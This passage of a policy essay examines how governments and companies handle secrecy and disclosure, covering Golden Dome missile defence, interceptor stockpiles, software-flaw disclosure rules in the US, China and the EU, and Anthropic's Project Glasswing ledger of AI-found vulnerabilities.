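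Many members of Congress knew little more than the press. An aide to the House Armed Services Committee told Roll Call that lawmakers had "zero on the cost". Angus King, the senior member of the minority on the Senate subcommittee that oversees missile defence, said he did not know what technology the Pentagon would deploy or which parts of the country it would protect. Leading Republicans had learned more in classified briefings, and the subcommittee's chair, Deb Fischer, said she was comfortable with the information she had. Congress nevertheless used that month's defence act to require the president to answer a dozen questions about the programme every year.

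Some performance figures became public because companies needed them. In December 2025, the Pentagon published a contract solicitation with figures for the speed of the space-based interceptors, the time they would have to reach a missile, and the altitude at which they would have to hit it. A rival's engineers could use such figures to work out how quickly a missile's motor must burn out for the missile to escape. But the Pentagon withheld the overall size of the shield, which a rival would need to know to be reassured.

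Some of the gaps may reflect indecision as well as secrecy. In late 2025, the House aide described Golden Dome as more a set of options than a plan. Guetlein told senators in April 2026 that the architecture now had full approval, but he has also said that the space-based interceptors may prove unaffordable. The Arms Control Association reports that twelve contractors had passed ground tests of interceptor parts by August and that flight tests will begin in 2027. Until then, Guetlein himself may not know how many interceptors the country will buy.

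### The argument over what to keep secret

The Pentagon has said from the start that rivals would exploit anything it disclosed. In May 2026 Guetlein cited the threat from foreign intelligence as the reason for releasing so little. The transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026) shows that King had asked him the previous month whether the defence against Chinese missiles would rely on THAAD and Patriot, the Army's existing interceptor systems. Guetlein said it would be "something different". He mentioned lasers and ways of stopping missiles before launch, but refused to discuss specific weapons or "magazine depth", the number of shots the defence has before it runs out.

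Secrecy is easiest to justify for the parts of Golden Dome that do not exist yet. The second stage is due by 2035. A rival that learned its design in 2026 would have nine years to develop missiles that could evade it, while the United States was still paying to build the system.

On 17 June 2026 ten members of Congress, nine Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders, wrote to Hegseth to demand more openness. They accepted that he might withhold design details or performance specifications, but saw "no reasonable justification" for hiding the system's mission and the number of interceptors. They asked how many missiles of what types the system was meant to stop, how the administration expected Russia and China to react, and which parts of the plan it intended to keep secret.

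They were asking for something close to partial transparency. The number of interceptors would be of some use to an attacker, but the United States has for years published how many it has in Alaska and California, even though North Korea, the country they are meant to stop, has the most use for that number. Interceptors in orbit would be hard to hide because other countries track satellites and could count thousands of new ones as they went up. Keeping the planned number secret therefore gives only temporary protection.

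Secrecy can also slow the defence it is supposed to protect. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued in November 2025 that contractors were "guessing instead of building", and that Golden Dome would never be built unless the Pentagon explained it. He blamed a gag order that applied even to discussions with Congress (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Golden Dome implementation plan under review, Congress may get look this week*). Karako supports missile defence, so his complaint is harder to dismiss as an attempt to stop the programme.

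### What the budget office could work out

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, had no official design for Golden Dome, so its analysts devised one that would meet the requirements of Trump's January 2025 order. In *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System*, published on 12 May 2026, they estimated that this system would cost about $1.2 trillion to develop, deploy and run for 20 years.

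More than 60 percent of that would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten long-range missiles launched at about the same time. An interceptor has three to five minutes to reach a missile before the missile's motor burns out, so it has to be nearby, in an orbit 300 to 500 km up. Satellites that low cannot stay above one country, so most are over the wrong place at any given moment. Firing two interceptors at each of ten missiles requires 20 within reach, or about one in every 390 in orbit.

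The thin air at that height also drags satellites down within about five years. Keeping 7,800 satellites in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000 satellites, at an average of $22 million each, according to the extracts in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The office calculated that five times as many interceptors would raise the cost of the space layer roughly fourfold, to about $3 trillion.

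The whole system, including its ground-based layers, could fully engage an attack by North Korea or a small one by Russia or China. A full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm it. The CBO added that engaging an attack would not guarantee defeating it, since some interceptors will miss.

Guetlein, whose own figure is $185 billion over about a decade, replied two days later that the analysts were "not estimating what we're building". He said they had taken old technology and multiplied it across the country's geography. Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026) reports that other defenders of the programme also disputed the estimate but would not explain in detail where it was wrong. The objection is partly fair, because the CBO priced the president's order rather than the Pentagon's plan, as it acknowledged. But outsiders could not check whether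 the real design was cheaper because it was cleverer or because it would do less.

Guetlein also complained that the CBO "didn't come and ask us what we're building", according to Aerospace America. In August David Mosher, who runs the CBO's national security analysis, said his staff had asked for briefings and received none. He thought a briefing would probably not have changed the estimate, since it would have described a different system, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026). The CBO received its first briefing on 24 September, five days before Mosher was due to testify to the Senate.

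Anyone could compare the two sums without a briefing. At the CBO's average price, a single set of 7,800 orbiting interceptors would cost about $172 billion. That is nearly all of Guetlein's budget, and it doesn't include replacement satellites or anything on the ground. Unless he can buy interceptors far more cheaply or pay for them from other budgets, the space layer of his shield must be too small to engage ten missiles at once. The CBO similarly concluded that the Pentagon was planning either a more limited system or one partly funded from other defence accounts. Karako had predicted in November 2025 that the architecture would be more limited than people expected. In September 2026 Guetlein said the priority was stopping a decapitation strike or a rogue state's attack, which suggests that Karako was right, at least about the first stage.

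Secrecy thus hid the details of Golden Dome's design much better than it hid the system's modest scale. Senators most wanted to know who would be protected, and secrecy left that question open. In April Guetlein had said that the system would cover the entire homeland, including Alaska and Hawaii. At the hearing on 29 September, King said that nationwide coverage seemed to be "not in the cards" and asked who was protected and who was not (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*).

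The programme's supporters in Congress have also begun to treat secrecy as a problem. Fischer said in September that they needed to win over colleagues with more information (Defense Daily, *Fischer Says Golden Dome Boosters Need To Increase Capitol Hill Support*). Almost all of Golden Dome's money has come through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate majority pass spending without the other party's votes. In November the Senate's Republican-led appropriations committee cut the $17 billion request in a draft bill and warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). That warning concerns the source of the money, so the cut can't be blamed on secrecy alone. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the same week that work was continuing with money committed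 earlier (DefenseScoop, 2026, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*).

### Did secrecy make Russia and China assume the worst?

The CBO wrote that the strategic effects of a shield like the one it examined would depend on how capable an adversary believed it to be. Russia and China could overwhelm it with the missiles they already have, but might build more to make sure they stay ahead. The shield might also deter small attacks while encouraging larger ones, a possibility also reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

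Uncertainty could add to such a build-up. Suppose Russia wants 100 warheads to get through after an American first strike. If it knows the shield can stop 10, it needs 110 to survive. If it knows only that the shield can stop between 10 and 60, a cautious planner will want 160, and the extra 50 are due only to secrecy. The published budget narrows the range, since $185 billion will not buy a large space layer at prices close to the CBO's. But Russian planners cannot tell how much money will come from other accounts, or what a later president will add.

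There is little public evidence that Russia or China has reasoned this way, since their 2025 joint statement objected to Washington's announced aims rather than to the missing details. The CBO's report could have reassured them, because it showed that even a shield costing over a trillion dollars would not stop a large attack. Yet that same month the two governments again accused Washington of endangering strategic stability. This is only weak evidence that facts make no difference, because the report described a hypothetical system and Guetlein had publicly disowned it, so Moscow and Beijing could not use it to put a limit on the real one.

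Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, thinks that Russia's and China's objections have little to do with stability. He told senators in April that both countries build their own missile defences while insisting that the United States stay vulnerable, and that they want to preserve their ability to threaten it. If he is right, publishing the number of interceptors would not reassure them. But publication, which the Pentagon has not tried, could show other governments that the complaint was exaggerated.

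### Counting interceptors from the outside

A missile defence can fail by running out of interceptors, even if they all work. The United States classifies its interceptor stocks, but its recent wars have used up a large part of them. In the Twelve-Day War of 2025, it fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s at Iranian ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?* (April 2026). Lockheed Martin can make 96 THAAD interceptors a year, so the war used more than a year and a half of production. The United States had received no new THAAD interceptors since August 2023, and deliveries were not due to resume until 2027.

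In 2026 American forces fought Iran again, for 39 days before a ceasefire. CSIS studied seven munitions that would also matter in a war with China, and estimated that the United States may have used more than half of its pre-war stock of four of them. Three of the seven are ground-attack missiles, so the four must include at least one type of interceptor. CSIS expected stocks of all seven to take one to four years to return to pre-war levels, which it thought were already too low for a war with China.

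The analysts made these estimates without secret records. The Pentagon's annual budget documents list how many missiles of each type it has bought and when the makers are due to deliver them. CSIS added up the deliveries over the 20 years that a missile typically lasts, left out those bought for other countries, and took off 5 percent for training and tests. It then subtracted what American forces had fired in earlier campaigns or sent to Ukraine. For the 2026 war, it combined Pentagon figures, data from Gulf states, the forces deployed in the region and their past patterns of use.

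Suppose budget documents show 1,000 deliveries of one interceptor. Subtracting 50 for training and 150 for an earlier war leaves 800. If the latest war used between 300 and 450, between 350 and 500 remain. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number fired in the latest war, and such figures are now more closely guarded than the number bought.

Officials have nevertheless tried to control what people conclude from public facts. In January 2026 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, published TIDALWAVE, a model of a war with China over Taiwan. The government had asked it to black out some passages before publication, though its authors said they had used only unclassified sources. According to Fox News, the report said the redactions were meant to keep an adversary from learning where the United States and its allies were weak, and from discovering weaknesses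 in its own forces and repairing them before the United States could exploit them. The Pentagon would not discuss the report but said it took seriously information that could affect operations "if aggregated or contextualized".

This is a reasonable worry, because many harmless facts can add up to a useful one. But even with redactions, the public version included the main finding that critical American munitions would start to become unavailable within five to seven days of heavy fighting and would run out completely within 35 to 40. China has plenty of analysts who can read the same sources. Classification still hides the exact stocks, however, and *Chapter 6* of the Heritage report, which covers munitions, acknowledged that not knowing them left significant uncertainty. A later Heritage study, *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* (Fein 2026), concluded that the interceptors needed against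 Chinese missiles would run out within days.

### What a rival gains and what the public loses

Knowing that stocks are low would mainly help a rival decide when to attack. CSIS estimates that it takes about 52 months to get from a budget proposal to the last delivery of an order, so China can expect the shortage to last for years even if Congress pays for replacements immediately. Knowing which interceptor is scarcest would also help China decide what to fire. CSIS is most concerned about THAAD, because stocks are low and there is no good substitute.

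The exact number of interceptors matters less to China than to a weaker country. If a defender fires two interceptors at each missile, 400 will run out after 200 missiles and 600 after 300. China has thousands of missiles and could launch either number. Iran's missile launches had fallen by 90 percent a week into the 2026 war, so for Iran, needing another 100 missiles could decide whether it was worth continuing. CSIS judged that the United States had enough munitions to go on fighting Iran in any plausible case, which suggests that learning the true figure would not have encouraged Tehran much.

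Foreign governments can also infer a shortage from how the United States responds to it. Washington told Switzerland that its Patriot order might arrive late, and may have moved parts of its THAAD system from South Korea to the Middle East. The administration has announced agreements with manufacturers to increase production and has asked Congress for far more missiles. Similarly, in Powell's model, a defender who repairs a weak site shows an attacker where it is. But leaving the stocks depleted to hide the shortage would be worse.

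The argument for secrecy is that no government should tell its enemies it is running low on munitions. The Patriot Post's *‘A Sobering Picture’ of Military Readiness* (2026), a conservative commentary from the first days of the 2026 war, defended Trump's boast of a "virtually unlimited supply" for this reason. During a war, admitting weakness could encourage the enemy to hold out. But claiming that there is no shortage goes further than refusing to give a number. Rivals can check that claim against the budget documents, though most voters will not.

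Officials have since given the public conflicting accounts. Some told reporters that the United States might be unable to fully carry out its plans to defend Taiwan, while another said there was "no shortage of munitions", as quoted in CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*. Without official figures, voters cannot tell who is right or judge whether the war with Iran was worth the greater risk in the Pacific that CSIS says Trump accepted. Members of Congress may see the real numbers in classified briefings, but they cannot cite them to explain their votes.

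The American stockpile, like the British depots of 1932, has a shortage that will take years to fill, and secrecy would have to hide it for that long. That is unlikely, because suppliers, allies and budget documents all reveal parts of the shortage. The government has a stronger case for hiding where the remaining interceptors are and how many protect each base. Outsiders cannot work out either from a budget, and commanders can change both within weeks.

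## Government rules for disclosing software flaws

A software company can often repair a flaw in weeks and send the repair, called a patch, to every customer at once, while the United States needs years to rebuild its stock of interceptors. Telling the right people about a software flaw can therefore get rid of it, although telling them about a gap in a missile shield usually won't close the gap.

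A patch protects everyone who uses the product. Friedman, Moore and Procaccia noted in *Cyber-sword v. cyber-shield* (2010) that about 90 percent of the world's internet users ran Microsoft Windows. If an American agency reports a flaw in Windows, Microsoft's patch protects Chinese ministries as well as American hospitals, and the agency can no longer use the flaw to spy on the ministries.

A patch also reveals where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one. In Powell's model, repairing a weak site reveals it too, but the site is safer once the repair is done. A software patch protects customers only after they install it. Those who delay are worse off than before, because more attackers now know about the flaw.

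### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the early 1990s, researchers who found a software flaw usually reported it privately, to the maker or to the CERT Coordination Center, a team in Pittsburgh that the Pentagon had funded since 1988. Many complained that makers did nothing for months. Some began to publish everything they found, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. This practice became known as full disclosure.

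Supporters of public disclosure argued that a company has little reason to spend money fixing a flaw its customers don't know about. They added that criminals might already be using the flaw, and that customers who heard about it could at least switch the product off. There is some evidence for the first point. In 2010, economists Ashish Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

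The best-known reply came from Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, in October 2001. Several worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, had just caused enormous damage, and Culp blamed researchers who published working instructions for attacks. He argued that customers needed to know that a flaw existed and how to protect themselves, but not how to exploit it. Slow patching was also a problem, since Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind one of the worms, Code Red, about a month before the worm appeared, and many customers had not installed it.

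Most of the industry settled on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and the public only after a fix or a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in its own and other companies' products, has allowed 90 days since 2014, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. In January 2020, it reported that makers were fixing nearly 98 percent of its finds by the deadline.

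A strict deadline can still expose customers. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google refused, arguing that a deadline with exceptions soon stops putting pressure on anyone. Both sides have a point, but the high rate of fixes suggests that such cases are rare.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of partial transparency. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it now names the maker, the product and the disclosure deadline. It publishes no technical details, so an attacker learns which product to search but not where in it the flaw is. Project Zero wanted to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products and would have to pass on the patch.

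### How quickly attackers follow

The case for publishing a flaw's details along with its patch depends on customers installing the patch before attackers can use those details, and many do not. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch, as Poireault (2026) reported in October in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*.

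Attackers often start exploiting software flaws within days of disclosure. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). For high-severity flaws, the average was three days (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 flaws exploited from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attackers tried to exploit 36 percent of them within a day of publication and another 27 percent within a week.

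Other measures look either much worse or much better. Google's researchers found that the first attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The estimate for 2025 is seven days before the patch, which Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes to mean that attacks routinely begin before a patch exists. But VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93 percent in 2025 to 23.43 percent in the first half of 2026, though the median time from publication to known exploitation shortened from 120 days to 80.

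Differences in method explain part of the disagreement between these figures. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average time from patch to first attack below zero. For example, if attackers first used two flaws 60 and 10 days before the patch and three others 1, 10 and 24 days after it, the average is minus seven days, even though three of the five attacks came after the patch. VulnCheck counts every flaw it newly learned was under attack, including old ones, which lengthens its median. CrowdSec counts attempts on its own users' servers, many of which presumably fail.

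Attackers also ignore most flaws. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, a number that held steady while the total number of published flaws grew quickly. Publishing a flaw is therefore usually harmless, but when it isn't, customers may have only a few days to protect themselves. A deadline that gives the maker three months to release a patch doesn't help customers who take another three months to install it.

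### How often two parties find the same flaw

A government that keeps a software flaw secret risks someone else finding it. Several studies have tried to measure how often this happens.

| Study | Flaws examined | How often someone else found them |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Ozment | Flaws reported to Microsoft, 2002–2004 | About 8 percent, before publication |
| RAND Corporation, 2017 | About 200 secret flaws from a private collection | About 6 percent within a year |
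| Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017 | More than 4,300 publicly recorded flaws, mostly in browsers and Android phones | 15 to 20 percent within a year |

The studies looked at different kinds of flaws. Companies pay researchers to search browsers and phones, so two people often find the same flaw there. The flaws in RAND's collection had survived because they were hard to find, and the typical one lasted about seven years. Both methods probably miss some cases, because a spy agency that finds a flaw doesn't report it to the maker. Rediscovery rates may also have risen since 2017, now that many people can search the same code with similar AI tools.

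On these figures, rediscovery is a fairly small danger over short periods. At a rediscovery rate of 20 percent a year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day deadline is about 5 percent. Over seven years, the chance rises to almost 80 percent, or about a third at RAND's lower rate.

A flaw that an agency keeps secret can also leak without anyone rediscovering it. According to *The Washington Post*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, used a Windows flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its hacking tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In April the thieves published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May, two months after the patch, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that disabled more than 200,000 computers, including many in British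 hospitals.

### Why rivals hoard flaws

Two states may each do better by keeping the software flaws they find, even when both would be safer if they reported every flaw. Moore, Friedman and Procaccia modelled this in *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* with two states that use the same software. A state that finds a flaw can hoard it or report it, but doesn't know whether its rival found it first. If only one state holds the flaw, that state gains 1 and its rival loses 1. Each state also loses δ to criminals and other attackers as long as the flaw isn't fixed. If either state reports the flaw, the software's maker fixes it at once and both states get 0.

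Suppose the states are equally skilled, so each has an even chance of finding the flaw first, and the other then has an even chance of finding it too. If δ is 0.2, these are the expected payoffs, with state A's listed first.

| | B reports | B hoards |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 0, 0 | −0.3, 0.2 |
| A hoards | 0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

If A hoards and B reports, A gains only when it finds the flaw first and B never finds it, which happens a quarter of the time. A then gets 1 minus 0.2, or 0.8, which averages to 0.2 across all cases. If both hoard, their gains and losses from exclusive flaws cancel out, and each loses 0.2 to crime.

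States A and B each do better by hoarding flaws, whatever the other does. Both therefore hoard and get −0.2, although each would have got 0 if both had reported. If δ rises above one third, one state hoards and the other reports. Both report only in the extreme case where the harm from crime equals the value of an exclusive flaw.

Moore and colleagues then let the chance of rediscovery, r, vary separately. For equally skilled states, their model implies that both hoard as long as

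δ ≤ (1 − r) / (1 + r)

The threshold is one third when r is 0.5, about 0.67 when r is 20 percent, and about 0.85 at Ozment's 8 percent. So at the rates researchers have measured, both states would keep hoarding flaws even if the damage from crime equalled most of an exclusive flaw's value.

In a second version of the model, states attack with the flaws they keep. A state that expects to strike before its rival always prefers to keep a flaw for an attack, however skilled the rival is. Moore and colleagues use this to explain why the United States resisted a Russian proposal to ban offensive cyber operations. The United States suspected that Russia would cheat and attack while the United States only defended.

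The models assume that software makers patch immediately, which favours reporting. They also assume only one rival and one decision. In practice the same states find flaws year after year, and each could in principle agree to report as long as the other did. But neither can see which flaws the other is keeping secret. This is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because an inspector who saw a rival's hoarded flaws could have them all fixed.

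### Four ways to share unfixed flaws

Governments and companies have nevertheless set up ways to share information about unfixed flaws with a limited group. The four arrangements below differ in who learns of a flaw before customers can protect themselves.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Who learns of the flaw | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | A government agency finds or acquires a flaw | Other agencies, and the maker if they decide to report it | About a week for the agencies' views, then seven business days to tell the maker |
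| China's 2021 rules | A maker learns of a flaw in its product | The industry ministry, and through it the police and the national response centre | 48 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A maker learns that attackers are using a flaw | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |
| Microsoft Active Protections Program | Microsoft prepares a patch | Selected security companies | Up to two weeks before the patch |

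### The American review

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process dates from 2010. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes its steps. An agency that finds a flaw sends a description to a secretariat and recommends keeping it secret or disclosing it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, including the CIA, the NSA, and the departments of Homeland Security and Energy. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, a board votes. When the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are using the flaw.

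Agencies don't have to submit flaws for review if they bought them under a non-disclosure agreement, or if a foreign government shared them under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies barely followed the process in its first few years. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and it did so internally. A new charter in 2017 shifted the process towards disclosure, unless there was an "overriding interest" in using the flaw.

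Officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed, but they gave no counts. The first counts appeared in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a one-page document that Senator Ron Wyden published as the Biden administration was ending. According to the appendix, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new and ten were flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years. Congress had also asked how many of the 39 flaws the makers had since patched, but the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

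This aggregate transparency gave away almost nothing an attacker could use, but it didn't reassure critics much because it left out how many flaws the government kept. If the old figure of 90 percent still held, 29 new disclosures would imply that the board kept only about three of that year's new flaws. The release of ten older flaws in a single year suggests that the board had been keeping more than three a year, or had built up a stock over many years. Neither inference covers the exempt flaws. Publishing the number kept would reveal to a rival the size of the American stock but not which products were affected, so the security case for hiding that number is weaker than the case for hiding the flaws themselves.

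The NSA has sometimes been more open about individual flaws. In January 2020 it let Microsoft publicly credit it with reporting a serious flaw in Windows. This showed that the NSA had given up a flaw it could have exploited, but China and Russia still could not tell which others it had kept.

The government may have to change how it decides which software flaws to keep secret. In *After the Flood*, written with Jason Healey of Columbia University, Daniel (2026) argues that the number of flaws AI is about to uncover requires such changes.

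### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021 China has required companies, including foreign ones that sell there, to report flaws in their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. They must also repair the flaws promptly. Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before a patch exists, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

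Parts of this resemble coordinated disclosure, and a government has a legitimate interest in learning quickly about weaknesses in its own networks. But the ministry learns about a flaw long before most makers can fix it. If the repair takes 60 days, officials know about the flaw for 58 days while ordinary users can't protect themselves.

The government has also enforced the duty to report to the ministry. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in millions of products, and told the American foundation that maintains it. This was normal practice and helped protect users everywhere. The following month the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

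Several pieces of evidence link reported flaws to Chinese hacking. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, found that the industry ministry shares the reports with China's national response centre. The centre passes flaws to partners that include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, and a company with past links to military hacking. Microsoft observed in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rules were a likely reason.

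Chinese hackers had already used a flaw in this way before the 2021 rules. In November 2018, a researcher won a prize at a Chinese hacking contest for breaking into an iPhone. According to *MIT Technology Review*, hackers working for the state used the same method to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, before Apple fixed the flaw two months later.

These findings show that companies' reports of flaws can reach spies and that the Chinese government has a motive to pass them on. They don't show that any particular attack used a flaw from a compulsory report. Microsoft's observation could also have other explanations, such as Chinese agencies' years of recruiting skilled hackers. Foreign companies still have good reason to act as if spies are using the reports, because they would be unlikely to find out until after an attack.

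### Europe's reporting duty

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers far fewer flaws than the Chinese rules. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report a flaw once they learn that attackers are using it. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes the process. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available. One national response team receives each report and forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally gets a copy at the same time.

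In October 2023, while the law was still in draft, about 50 security experts from companies and campaign groups wrote an open letter against this duty. They warned that dozens of government agencies would gain access to an up-to-date database of unfixed flaws, which foreign hackers would want to break into and some European governments might use for spying. They also warned that rushed reporting might disrupt work on the patch and discourage researchers from telling makers about flaws. They wanted lawmakers to ban governments from using the reports offensively, and to have the reporting deadline start running only once a fix existed.

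Their first fear had a precedent. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws in 2013. Microsoft looked for later attacks that used the stolen information and found none, but the case shows that even a company with a large security staff can have such a list stolen.

The final law addresses part of the objection. The 72-hour notification needs to describe only the general nature of the flaw, and the full description comes after a remedy is available. In exceptional cases, makers can ask for tighter handling, and ENISA then sees only partial information until the national team releases the rest. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that the platform has security measures to protect confidentiality, and that national teams may delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. Makers must report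 only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so the stored reports are less valuable to a thief than a list of flaws nobody has used.

These measures protect well against theft, though an attacker can learn from even a general description which product to examine. They protect less against spying, because the national teams belong to the governments that the experts were worried about.

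The platform opened on the day the reporting duty began. Companies file reports in English, and they enter each one by hand in a web form because the platform's first version doesn't connect to their own systems. The platform has run for less than three months, which is too short to show whether the stored reports are safe, since a spy who got in would try to stay unnoticed. The risk will also grow, because ENISA plans to let companies voluntarily report other flaws, including some that no attacker is known to have found and that would be much more useful to a thief.

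### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008 Microsoft has run a program that tells selected security companies, such as antivirus makers, about flaws shortly before it releases the patches. The companies can then block attacks from the day a patch is released, which protects customers who are slow to install it. Members promise to keep the information secret. In 2012, after details of a Windows flaw had leaked, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking that promise.

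In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation, at a contest in Berlin. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but attacks had begun the day before. The patches were incomplete, and Microsoft released more later that month. Microsoft identified three Chinese groups among the attackers and linked two of them to the Chinese state. The victims included the American agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, later found that at least two groups used the flaw before patches were available and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security.

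The timing made people suspect a leak. Dustin Childs, whose team at the security company Trend Micro runs the contest, said Microsoft had sent warnings to members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was examining whether a member had passed on the details. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme, and Chinese law made it risky for them to keep a flaw from their government.

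But no public evidence shows that a member leaked this flaw. Attackers could have found it independently, since skilled hackers knew from the contest that SharePoint contained a serious flaw. The chance of that happening in the seven weeks between the contest and the first attacks was therefore probably higher than the 3 percent or so implied by an average rediscovery rate of 20 percent a year. A leak could also have come from somewhere else, such as the contest or Microsoft itself. The attacks after 8 July have a simpler explanation, since by then anyone could study the patch.

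Microsoft changed the programme without waiting for proof. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive code demonstrating a flaw. They now get a general written description when the patch comes out. Members in other countries still get details early, but Chinese customers who rely on Chinese security firms may have to wait longer for protection.

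## Weaknesses found by AI and released in stages

Microsoft's early-warning programme covers flaws that Microsoft is about to patch. In 2026, AI models were finding thousands of flaws in free software, which volunteers often maintain, and a few in the mathematics of encryption, which no single company can patch. Whoever finds such a weakness has to decide whom to tell first and what to tell everyone else in the meantime.

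### Project Glasswing and its ledger

By April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it rated better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expected similar models to spread before long, perhaps to less careful owners. It therefore kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected companies and open-source projects use the model to search important software for flaws before similar models spread.

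By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners in its Glasswing programme had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) names Microsoft and Cisco among the partners. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme to create three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

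Partners repair their own products privately, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws they have found or fixed. Outsiders can follow only Anthropic's own search of open-source software. Anthropic reports the flaws it finds there to the software's maintainers and records them in a public ledger.

Each ledger entry contains a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description of a flaw. Anyone who later receives the description can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. Changing one letter of the description would produce a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the description. Until Anthropic reports a flaw to the maintainers, the ledger shows only its hash and a date. Anthropic then adds the severity and the date of discovery. It names the software and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes.

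The hashes let outsiders check that Anthropic didn't rewrite its findings afterwards. They are weaker evidence of when Anthropic made those findings, because the dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared online. The hashes also don't show who else has seen a flaw, so a Chinese official who suspects that the NSA receives copies could not find out from the ledger.

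Anthropic's dashboard gave these totals on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without an outside check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

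The security company VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic's higher total of 629 fixes probably includes patches that the ledger doesn't yet mark, perhaps because the disclosure window is still open. Most of the reported flaws remain unfixed, 88 percent on Anthropic's figures and 96 percent on VulnCheck's.

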